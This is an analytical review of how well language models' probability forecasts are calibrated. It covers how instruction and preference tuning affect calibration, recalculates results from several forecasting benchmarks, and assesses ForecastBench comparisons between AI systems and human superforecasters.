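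*On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024) compared Llama 3.1 70B's calibration on trivia questions before and after tuning and concluded that earlier work may have overestimated how much tuning harms calibration. The same model had the smallest increase in the table above. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the developer's tuning method, so a result for one model family can't be assumed to hold for another.

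### Instruction tuning, preference tuning and rewards for correct answers

Developers usually release only a base model and a final model. The final model may have gone through several kinds of tuning, which affect calibration differently.

Instruction tuning trains a model on example answers, usually with the same log loss as pretraining. The model therefore still minimises its loss by matching frequencies, but these are now the frequencies in the example answers. Preference tuning replaces log loss with a reward. This also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO has no separate reward model but aims for the same optimum as the formula above.

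Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effects of instruction tuning and preference tuning by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version trained with DPO after instruction tuning. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Because the DPO version had also been through instruction tuning, the extra error must come from the preference stage. This is the clearest evidence that preference tuning itself worsens calibration, but it comes from a single small model released in 2023.

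Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code, and reward the model when its final answer is correct. As β approaches 0, this reward pushes the model to put all its probability on the most likely answer, however uncertain that answer is. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model writes 60% or 99% beside it, so this training can leave the stated confidence uncorrected, however wrong it is. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that adding a Brier term to the reward, which penalises overconfidence, improves both accuracy and calibration. A later section covers this kind of training.

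The Mistral comparison stopped at preference tuning, so it didn't test rewards for correct answers. The finished models in the other studies may combine all three kinds of tuning, so an increase in their ECE can't be attributed to any one kind.

### A test on uncertain outcomes

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) report the closest matched test on uncertain real outcomes in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. They gave models ten facts about a person from the 2018 American Community Survey, such as age and place of birth, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same ten facts can have different incomes, so a good forecast is often far from both 0 and 1.

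Each cell gives the base model's ECE, then the tuned model's. The token probabilities come from a choice between answers A and B. The test used 160,000 people, so chance error is negligible.

| Model | Token probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
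| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.36 / 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 / 0.61 | 0.15 / 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 / 0.63 | 0.37 / 0.28 |

Tuning made the token probabilities less well calibrated in six of the eight pairs. But the base models were also badly calibrated, with errors of 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.03 for a simple statistical model fitted to data on 1.5 million other people. This fits the earlier point that calibration on familiar text doesn't guarantee calibration elsewhere. The base models' probabilities were bunched around 50%, while the tuned models' were often close to 0% or 100%. Llama 3 70B went from underconfident by 7 percentage points on average to overconfident by 22.

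Cruz and colleagues also varied how many facts about each person they gave Mixtral 8x7B. Place of birth and race alone don't predict income well, so every probability based only on them should have been moderate. Both the base and tuned versions gave less confident probabilities when they had fewer facts, but the tuned model's were still too extreme and varied much more from person to person. Their standard deviation was 0.16 to 0.41 across all amounts of information, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base model.

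Predicting incomes still differs from forecasting events. The incomes already existed when the models were trained, and statistics about them were probably common in the training text. The test also repeats one question about thousands of people, so one error about American incomes can shift every forecast in the same direction. Questions about elections, wars and share prices would not share a single error like this.

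### What is missing for real-world events

None of the studies above showed what preference tuning does to event forecasts, which would require scoring a base model and its tuned versions on the same resolved questions. Yuan and colleagues call some of the models in EVOLVECAST, their test of forecast updates, "base", but those models had already been instruction-tuned. Dai and colleagues used resolved events, but their results are for tuned models.

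A good test would show the base model a few solved forecasting questions in its prompt, since otherwise it may make errors only because it didn't recognise the task. Every question should concern events after the latest data used in pretraining or tuning. Researchers should measure the Yes/No probability before any reasoning and also ask for a stated probability. With as many questions as Dai and colleagues used, researchers could easily detect an effect as large as the average one on MMLU.

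The effect of preference tuning is harder to study in closed models. Cruz and colleagues could test GPT-4o mini only after tuning, because no base version was available. Unless developers publish their own comparisons, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, outside researchers can only infer the effect from open models, which may have been tuned quite differently.

### Do stated probabilities recover what is lost?

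Tian and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback often state confidence that is better calibrated than the confidence implied by their sampled answers. This suggests that the damage to calibration may not matter much to someone who simply asks for a number. The Census test supports this in part. In seven of the eight tuned models, stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities. The stated probabilities had an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.33 for the tuned models' token probabilities and 0.20 for the base models'. Asking for a number therefore brought the average error back to about the base level, which was still high. GPT-4o mini's stated probabilities were much better, with an ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.24 for its token probabilities.

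On the income task, stated probabilities got better after tuning for four of the eight models and worse for the other four, and the average barely changed. These results don't show that tuning improves stated probabilities, although Cruz and colleagues conclude that it generally does.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence was worse calibrated after tuning in all six of their model pairs. For Llama 3.1 70B with the chat template, the ECE rose from 0.17 to 0.41, and for Gemma 3 27B it rose from 0.52 to 0.68. Their method makes these errors unusually large, because they presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer and asked how confident it was. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that always answered 95% would have an ECE of 0.70. The test mainly measures whether a model gives low confidence to a wrong answer presented as its own.

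Presenting the same answers as coming from the user reduced the ECE of the stated percentages by 0.18 on average. The reduction was 0.09 for GPT-5.2, so the effect isn't limited to small open models. A forecasting prompt that asks for the probability of a named event avoids much of this problem, because it doesn't include an earlier answer from the model. If a system asks a model to review its own forecast, presenting that forecast as someone else's may be worth testing.

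Miao and Ungar argue that tuned models still contain the information needed for calibrated confidence but don't use it when stating a number. They found a pattern of activations in base models that controls stated confidence, and subtracted it from the tuned versions. Average stated confidence fell from 88% to 39% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 88% to 11% in Llama-3.1-8B, which shows that the pattern still controls stated confidence after tuning. But lowering every number equally would also reduce the average, so the result doesn't show that the tuned models could still distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The base models' stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, so preference tuning can't be the only cause of poor calibration.

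For forecasting, the ranking ability a model gains from tuning may matter more than the calibration it loses. In the Census test, most tuned models were better than their base versions at ranking people by income from token probabilities, and none were worse. Gemma 7B's ranking score rose from 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance, even though its ECE rose from 0.24 to 0.61. Recalibration can reduce calibration error without changing the ranking. A developer with access to both versions should therefore recalibrate each on the same resolved questions before comparing them, because the version with better raw calibration may not give better forecasts.

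## How far current models' forecasts match outcomes

Some current models' forecasts match outcomes about as closely as chance variation in those outcomes allows, while others are clearly miscalibrated. Published test results range from severe overconfidence to no consistent error, partly because researchers measured calibration in different ways.

Many forecasting benchmarks don't fully measure calibration. Wang and colleagues compare their own benchmark with seven others and judge that only two of the seven fully measure it. The two are Prophet Arena, which collects live forecasts on prediction-market events, and BTF-2, a backtest that gathers articles for each question while the question is still open.

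The tests in the table differ in most factors that could affect calibration. Nel created KalshiBench, Li and colleagues created RMF (Resolved Market Forecasting), and Wang and colleagues created FABench. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for every match of the 2026 football World Cup before kick-off. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) collected forecasts for each Kalshi market at five points between its opening and closing.

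| Test | Questions | Models | Information allowed | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KalshiBench | 300 from Kalshi | 5 | Question and rules | 40% |
| RMF | 3,000 from Polymarket, half of them resolved from 30 June 2025 | 6 | Question only | About 32% of the newer half |
| FABench | 287 in nine domains | 8 with and without search, 2 without | None, an archive, the web, or both | 62% |
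| LLM-SoccerArena | 104 matches | 7 | With and without web search | Three possible outcomes per match |
| TimeSeek | 150 from Kalshi, asked five times | 10 | With and without web search | 27% |

(Li and colleagues don't state the RMF share. The base-rate score of 0.216 implies either 32% or 68%, and most Polymarket questions resolve no.)

### Probability of yes, or confidence in the answer

Nel reported systematic overconfidence in all five models tested on KalshiBench, with ECEs from 0.120 to 0.395. The prompt didn't make clear whether the model should write the probability of yes or its confidence in its own answer, but Nel charted every number as a probability of yes.

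The published counts show which models this affected. A model that gives the probability of yes should give 50% or more about as often as it answers yes.

| Model | Answered yes | Wrote 50 or more | Published ECE | Average confidence | Answers right | Wrong above 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | 74% | 69% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | 74% | 64% | 15% |
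| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | 82% | 66% | 32% |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | 79% | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | 80% | 65% | 28% |

GPT-5.2 answered "yes" 69 times but gave a number of 50 or above 299 times, so at least 230 of its "no" answers came with a number that high. In those cases it was almost certainly giving its confidence in "no", not the probability of "yes". DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 apparently switched between the two meanings. The published expected calibration errors for these four models therefore don't measure how well their event probabilities were calibrated. Claude Opus 4.5's numbers mostly fit the probability of "yes", though it also gave 50 or above with at least 14 "no" answers.

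The last three columns largely avoid the problem, because Nel's confidence figures use the distance from 50%. A "no" counts as 95% confidence in no whether the number beside it is 5 or 95. By this measure the models were still overconfident, but much less so. GPT-5.2 was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time, a gap of 15 percentage points instead of the published 40. Claude's gap of less than 5 points could be due to chance.

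Nel also concluded that extended reasoning worsens calibration, based mainly on GPT-5.2 having the highest ECE. On the corrected measure, GPT-5.2 no longer stands out from Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, the other two models Nel describes as reasoning-enhanced. All three had larger gaps than Claude and DeepSeek, but the models come from different developers, and Nel didn't test any of them with reasoning switched on and off. The results therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

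### Overconfidence and hedging without search

Claude Opus 4.5's event probabilities were overconfident. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.120, more than four standard deviations above the 0.058 that chance alone would produce if the same forecasts were perfectly calibrated. A logistic regression on its ten bins gives a calibration slope of about 0.48, with a standard error of 0.09; perfect calibration would give a slope of 1. By this fit, events that Claude put at 90% happened about 68% of the time, and those it put at 10% happened about 21% of the time. A few numbers beside "no" answers were misread, which may exaggerate the error for high probabilities.

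Li and colleagues, by contrast, write that the Claude models in RMF converged on "the same hedged predictions". In their appendix, they give Murphy's decomposition for Claude Opus without saying whether this is version 4.1 or 4.6. In this decomposition, lower reliability scores and higher discrimination scores are better.

| Questions | Reliability | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
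| Resolved by the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| Resolved from 30 June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

The newer questions are the better test, because the model's training data may include the outcomes of the older ones. The reliability term on the newer questions was 0.012, and its square root gives a typical calibration error of about 11 percentage points. With ten bins and 1,500 questions, chance alone would produce a reliability term of only about 0.001. Removing all the calibration error would lower the Brier score from 0.193 to 0.181 and raise the improvement over a constant base-rate forecast from 10% to 16%.

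A reliability term doesn't distinguish overconfidence from hedging. Li and colleagues base their claim about hedging on the similarity of the models' errors. The average correlation between the squared errors of two Claude models rose from 0.53 on the older questions to 0.75 on the newer ones. But two models that give every event a probability of about 30% will have almost identical errors, because only the outcome changes from one question to the next. Such forecasts would count as hedging only if the observed frequencies were further from 50% than the forecasts.

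The two tests measured calibration errors of similar size but described them differently. Claude Opus 4.5's KalshiBench bins have a reliability term of 0.020, or about 0.012 after subtracting the part expected from chance. The same subtraction reduces the RMF figure to about 0.011. Neighbouring versions of Claude Opus therefore had nearly the same calibration error on different questions from different exchanges, but only KalshiBench shows the direction of the error.

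All four Claude models in RMF did better than the base-rate Brier score of 0.216, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 0.234. By Murphy's decomposition, a forecaster does worse than the base rate only if its calibration error (the reliability term) exceeds its discrimination. Qwen's reliability term must therefore be at least 0.018, which corresponds to a typical calibration error of at least 13 percentage points.

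### Current models compared with chance

FABench has the newest models and probably the hardest questions. Language-model agents wrote 254 of the 287 questions, and the rest came from Polymarket. Many are about whether a new figure will exceed a recent one, which often has no obvious answer. An example is whether UK growth in the second quarter of 2026 will be above the first quarter's 0.6%. Deadlines fell 2 to 184 days after the forecast date, with a median of 62 days.

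Wang and colleagues report ECEs of 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.139 for Qwen3.6-35B, a much smaller open model. All three could search both the archive and the web. As an earlier section showed, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.06 on this many questions, so Astra's figure is at the chance level, while Opus's and Qwen's are well above it.

The 0.052 difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between Astra and Opus is about 2.5 times its standard deviation, so Astra was probably better calibrated. The 0.029 difference between Opus and Qwen is too small to rank them. Both comparisons treat the questions as independent, which makes them look more precise than they are. The ECEs also don't show whether Opus and Qwen were overconfident or underconfident.

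Accuracy did not predict calibration, since Astra and Opus scored within one point of each other on the Brier Index. Even Astra's squared error was only 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast.

FABench also includes two models trained to return calibrated probabilities, JEV 1.13.0 and StartLux-Decision 27B. Without search, JEV had a Brier Index of 49.0 and StartLux 50.5, both below the 51.5 from always forecasting the base rate. Their calibration errors therefore outweighed any discrimination they had. With only 287 questions, some of the shortfall may be due to chance, and the comparison uses a base rate that nobody could have known in advance.

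Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes of some FABench questions were visible when the questions were written. This could affect the calibration figures. A question writer who can see outcomes may prefer surprising events, which would make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident, or events that went as expected, which would make the forecaster look underconfident.

Schröder and colleagues found no consistent calibration bias in football forecasts. The probabilities forecast a day before each match for a home win, a draw and an away win broadly matched how often those results occurred, with deviations in several ranges. The comparison used the average of seven models' forecasts, so one model's overconfidence could cancel another's underconfidence. That probably made little difference, because the models' probabilities were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.943. The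 small number of matches is a bigger limitation. With 104 matches, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would show average errors of about five percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate bias.

Each model in that test also gave a separate overall confidence score. The outcome the model rated most likely occurred 50% of the time in the group of forecasts with the lowest scores and 73% of the time in the group with the highest. The scores were useful for ranking forecasts, but Schröder and colleagues warn against reading them as the probability that a forecast is right.

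### The effect of searching for information

Searching lowered the ECE of seven of the eight FABench models. Qwen3.6-35B's rose from 0.125 to 0.139, which could be noise. If searching had no effect and the models were independent tests, seven or more of the eight would improve about 3.5% of the time. But the models all answered the same questions, so the evidence that searching improves calibration is weaker than that probability would imply.

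The evidence for better overall forecasts is stronger. The table gives each model's Brier Index without search and with both sources.

| Model | Without search | With search | Pages read per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 58.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 57.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 6.6 |
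| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 56.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 51.8 | 0.6 |

Models that read more pages generally gained more from search (rank correlation 0.83). Opus had the best score without search but read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. The models differ in other ways too, so more reading might not have helped Opus.

Searching doesn't always improve forecasts. In an earlier run with a forecast date of 1 March 2026, Wang and colleagues gave three models 232 questions written in the same way. Access to the archive lowered two of the three scores, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's, which fell from 54.1 to 52.6. That run allowed at most 20 searches and page reads per question, compared with 100 in the main test.

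Searching can make a wrong forecast more confident. One FABench question was whether the US Mint would release a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. Searching lowered every model's probability, to at most 35% when both sources were available. In the cases Wang and colleagues traced, the models had found the long production schedule of a gold coin and applied it to every Trump coin, missing a one-dollar coin that the Mint released on a faster schedule.

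Search also can't correct a mistake that other forecasters are making too. With or without search, the models gave probabilities from 72% to 99% that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. Industry forecasts were well above that figure, but the film took $43.1 million. Across all the questions, 76 average forecasts scored worse than a constant 50% both with and without search, 41 did so only without search, and 11 did so only with it.

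In LLM-SoccerArena, web access improved the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512. This score sums the squared errors on all three outcomes, so a forecast of equal probabilities scores 0.667. The models searched in only 84.5% of the cases where they could. Schröder and colleagues report no consistent bias either with or without search, so access to information doesn't explain why their result differs from Nel's.

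### Model generation and topic

Astra's results fit a trend of newer models being better calibrated, but Opus 5.5's don't. Its ECE of 0.110 with search is close to the 0.120 of Opus 4.5 without search in KalshiBench, and the chance level was almost the same in both tests. Opus 5.5 may have had harder questions, so Claude's calibration may still have improved. Nobody has yet published calibration figures for several generations of a model on the same recent questions.

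RMF compares versions on the same questions, but only by Brier score. On the newer questions, Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.017. That was one of five comparisons, so a difference this close to zero could be chance. Sonnet 4.6 was not significantly different from Sonnet 4.5, even though it may have seen some of the outcomes in training. Li and colleagues list its training cutoff as January 2026, after about 490 of its 1,152 newer questions had resolved, but that date is doubtful because they also list its release as December 2025.

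Brier scores vary a lot by topic, but the topics models do best on differ between tests. In RMF, the Claude models did better on weather questions, with Brier scores of 0.123 to 0.166, than on sports questions, with scores of 0.195 to 0.208. In FABench, weather was one of the worst topics, with an average Brier Index of 49.8 after the models had searched, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.25. Health was the best, at 63.2. Many FABench weather questions are about whether a month will exceed the official normal or the same month a year earlier, which may be harder to predict than a typical Polymarket weather question.

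These differences don't show that models are better calibrated on some topics than on others, since easy questions also improve the Brier score. Checking calibration by topic would require a reliability diagram for each topic, and most topics have too few questions for one. FABench, for example, has 13 questions on weather and 15 on geopolitics. In RMF, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same 34 questions.

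Topic also affects how much searching helps. In TimeSeek, searching improved all ten models' scores on macroeconomics and sports, but worsened seven models' scores on politics and six models' scores on science and technology. On politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search, but its squared error was 48% larger than the market's with search. TimeSeek reports no margins of error, and each topic had only 30 markets. In FABench, by contrast, technology was among the topics where searching helped most, and searching helped very little on sports.

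### Base rates and time to resolution

The share of a test's events that happen can affect whether a model's forecasts look too high or too low. Suppose a model's forecasts average 45% because it has learned roughly how often such questions resolve yes. They will be too high on average if 27% of the test's events happen, as in TimeSeek, and too low if 62% happen, as in FABench. Someone looking only at the high-probability forecasts would call the first result overconfidence and the second hedging, even though the model forecasts the same way in both tests.

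This explanation doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.5's results in KalshiBench. Its average forecast was 44%, and 40% of the events happened, so it leaned only slightly towards yes. Its low forecasts were also too low and its high forecasts too high, whereas a general lean towards yes would have made both too high. Wang and colleagues don't give the average forecast of each FABench model, so it is unknown whether the base rate contributed to those models' ECEs.

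The effect of time to resolution is harder to judge, because the most detailed results measure skill relative to market prices. Lee and colleagues calculate skill as 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so a positive score means the model beat the market price. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 scored +0.167 just after markets opened and −0.829 just before they closed, when all ten models did much worse than the market price.

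The models' forecasts may have improved even as they fell behind the market's. If the market's Brier score were 0.20 at opening and 0.05 just before closing, Claude's results would correspond to scores of 0.167 and 0.091. Its forecasts would have improved considerably, but the market's would have improved much more. TimeSeek therefore shows when models fall behind the market, but not how their calibration changes over time.

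Football forecasts barely improved as the match approached. For models with web access, the Brier score improved by 0.005 between the start of the tournament stage and the day before the match, and by another 0.002 in the last day. No test here reports calibration separately for short and long horizons. KalshiBench's questions all resolved within a 46-day period, and the median FABench deadline was about two months away, so neither provides much evidence about forecasts made a year ahead.

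The quantity charted has the clearest effect of the possible causes and accounts for most of the extreme overconfidence in KalshiBench. Correcting it lowers GPT-5.2's average error from 40 points to 15. RMF bases its claim of hedging on similar errors rather than a calibration chart, and LLM-SoccerArena was too small to rule out a moderate bias. The tests no longer clearly contradict each other once these problems are taken into account.

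### Forecasts below 10% and above 90%

KalshiBench gives the most direct evidence about extreme forecasts, because Nel published the count in every bin. The numbers below 10% are usable for all five models despite the ambiguous prompt. A model that writes 4 is almost certainly giving the probability of yes, because it is unlikely to choose an answer and then give it only a 4% chance of being right.

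| Model | Forecasts below 10% | Average forecast | Events that happened | 95% interval for the true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 5.4% | 7 (19%) | 10–35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4.8% | 2 (20%) | 6–51% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 3.9% | 26 (36%) | 26–47% |
| Kimi-K2 | 38 | 4.7% | 10 (26%) | 15–42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3.0% | 0 | No useful interval |

Claude, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 were clearly overconfident about events they rated unlikely, which happened more often than they forecast. Seven of Claude's 36 such events happened. If its forecasts had been calibrated, the chance of seven or more happening would have been only about 0.3%. GPT-4.1's forecasts, by contrast, were close to calibrated up to about 70% (see the first section). DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 made too few low forecasts to tell.

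Among forecasts above 90%, only Claude's are worth charting as event probabilities. It gave 20 such forecasts, averaging 94.6%, and 14 of the events happened (70%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 85%). This suggests clear overconfidence, but some of the other six forecasts may be "no" answers whose confidence Nel charted as the probability of "yes". The share of wrong answers avoids this problem because it counts both confident "yes" and confident "no" answers. Claude was wrong in 21% of the cases where its confidence exceeded 90%, compared with the roughly 5% its forecasts implied.

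GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 were wrong in 28% to 32% of such cases, so they too were overconfident when nearly certain. DeepSeek's 15% must mean 5 wrong answers out of 34, because it made only 49 forecasts in the lowest and highest bins combined. A calibrated model would do that badly about one time in twenty, which is too often to conclude firmly that DeepSeek was overconfident. All five models are now old, and none could search for information in this test.

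TimeSeek provides indirect evidence about a model that could search, Claude Opus 4.5. In 254 cases the market price was below 10% or above 90%. Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points in 81 of them, so it was either much less certain than the market or favoured the opposite outcome. The outcome that the market considered unlikely happened in 16 of the 81 cases, or 20%. The market was therefore too certain in these cases, but Claude's Brier score was still 72% higher (worse) than the market's. To score that badly, Claude must typically have given the unlikely outcome a probability of around 60%, which suggests that it often favoured the wrong outcome rather than just being more cautious than the market. Some of the 81 cases are the same market on different dates, so they are not all independent.

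There isn't enough published evidence to judge how well calibrated the newest models are at very low or very high probabilities. Wang and colleagues don't report how many FABench forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and the overall ECE can be low even when the error in those ranges is large. Suppose 29 of a model's 287 forecasts average 95%, but only 75% of those events happen. This 20-point error adds just 0.02 to the ECE. Astra's ECE of 0.058 therefore doesn't guarantee that its 95% forecasts come true 95% of the time.

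## Models compared with superforecasters and professional forecasters

Two projects regularly compare AI systems with top human forecasters on events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which uses superforecasters as its human standard. Metaculus runs tournaments that compare bots with its Pro Forecasters, people it pays because they did well in earlier tournaments. The best AI systems now score close to the best people in both projects, which measure overall accuracy rather than calibration.

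### What ForecastBench asks

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of yes/no question. Market questions come from four platforms where people forecast or trade: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One example asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Dataset questions come from templates that software fills in with regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. A typical one asks whether the Philippines will have more riots over a given 30 days than its recent average.

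Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, each for a different resolution date from a week to ten years away. A new round opens every two weeks, and each round now has 250 questions of each kind. The overall score gives the two kinds equal weight.

The human sample is much smaller. In *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of ForecastBench's data, Dominus (2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single date, 21 July 2024. They covered 200 questions between them, and the benchmark uses the median forecast on each. By August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved, along with 521 dataset forecasts. The dataset forecasts come from the other 110 questions, which each had five resolution dates in the first two years, allowing at most 550 resolved forecasts. The 57 market questions carry half the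 weight in the superforecasters' overall score.

In the first results, the superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001). Leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, were only about as accurate as the median forecast from a survey of the general public.

### How difficulty adjustment works

Today's systems haven't answered any of the questions the superforecasters answered, so the two groups' Brier scores aren't directly comparable. To account for this, ForecastBench subtracts a measure of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's squared error. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due.

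Suppose the superforecasters answer only question A, a model answers only question B, and both events happen.

| | Superforecasters, question A | Model, question B |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 80% | 40% |
| Forecast | 90% | 45% |
| Squared error of the forecast | 0.0100 | 0.3025 |
| Squared error of the price | 0.0400 | 0.3600 |
| Adjusted score | −0.0300 | −0.0575 |

Lower is better, so the superforecasters' raw error looks 30 times better than the model's. After the adjustment the model is ahead, because it improved more on a price that was badly wrong. But one question each is very little evidence. If event B hadn't happened, the model's adjusted score would have been 0.2025 − 0.16 = +0.0425, well behind the superforecasters' score.

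On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. To convert this to a Brier Index, ForecastBench first adds the market's average squared error over its whole pool of questions. In August 2026 that average was 0.0769, so the sum is 0.0596 and the index is 75.6.

The added constant changes as more questions resolve. It rose by 37% between April and August, and the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 although none of their forecasts had changed. Index scores from different dates therefore aren't comparable, and neither are percentage gaps in error. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the best AI's error on market questions about 50% above the superforecasters', at 0.059 against 0.039. With August's constant,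 the same difference would be about 33%.

Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty together from all the scores. In effect, it compares superforecasters with new models through older ones. If superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 on an earlier set of questions, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.02 on a later set, the inferred human lead is 0.01. That figure includes the chance errors of both comparisons. It is also accurate only if the old model forecasts as well on the later questions as on the earlier ones, even though its knowledge is going out of date. ForecastBench limits this problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

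The method seems to work reasonably well. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Dominus also looked for a bias from the mix of questions, because forecasters in general do best against the market price when it is near 50%. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. But a method that ranks hundreds of entries well can still get the order wrong when two are only 0.005 apart.

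### From a clear human lead to likely parity

*How well can large language models predict the future* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. GPT-4, released two years earlier, scored 0.131. The general public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear projection has them matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 was given market prices in its prompt and mostly repeated them, so its score partly reflects those prices.

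The institute then let outside teams enter systems with any tools they liked. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two of these systems had cut the gap to 0.017 by January 2026. One was a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20, which searched the web and averaged eight forecasts. The other, from the company Cassi, broke each question into smaller ones, gathered news on them and combined forecasts from several models.

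In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, the highest-ranked AI entry; 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries; and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind entry. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

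A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the tested direction, 41% of the time. So the test found no evidence of a difference, but there could still be one, since noisy data can produce a high p-value even when accuracy differs.

The uncertainty is easier to see on the market questions. By Dominus's figures, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173, a lead of about 0.005 for Cassi. The separate intervals for the two scores imply a 95% interval for the difference, from a superforecaster lead of 0.020 to a Cassi lead of 0.029. That range includes both a human lead as large as the overall gap of October 2025 and a larger AI lead.

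The Forecasting Research Institute gave similar warnings in its post, describing the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better and explaining that the comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results from it appear to be public yet. The latest detailed market scores, from August, were 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog essay from November 2026, claims that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans, citing ForecastBench as an example. ForecastBench's results only loosely support the claim of equality and don't yet support the claim that AI forecasters are better.

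### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in how models compare with superforecasters. Some of its objections are still sound, and the institute partly accepts them.

In July, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems that keep improving are being compared with human forecasts from a single date in 2024. The superforecasters had little chance to update and worked mostly alone, although Good Judgment Project research found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment counts about eight people per question, while even its smallest commercial projects use at least 16, along with reviewers who challenge the forecasts. The institute has responded with the new round. Good Judgment replies that another one-off round would only move the comparison to a later fixed date, and proposes a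 continuing contest in which both sides can update.

The age of the superforecasters' forecasts doesn't necessarily favour AI. On market questions, each side is scored relative to the market price at the time, so today's systems face a harder test than the superforecasters did if markets have become more accurate since 2024, and an easier one if markets have become less accurate. The forecasters' working conditions matter more, because the median of eight people working alone is easier to match than a superforecasting team.

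When the Forecasting Research Institute posted the October 2025 update on a discussion forum, one commenter thought the comparison was unfair to the models because it set a single model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. This objection is fair for GPT-4.5 but weaker for the later xAI and Cassi entries, which combine several forecasts.

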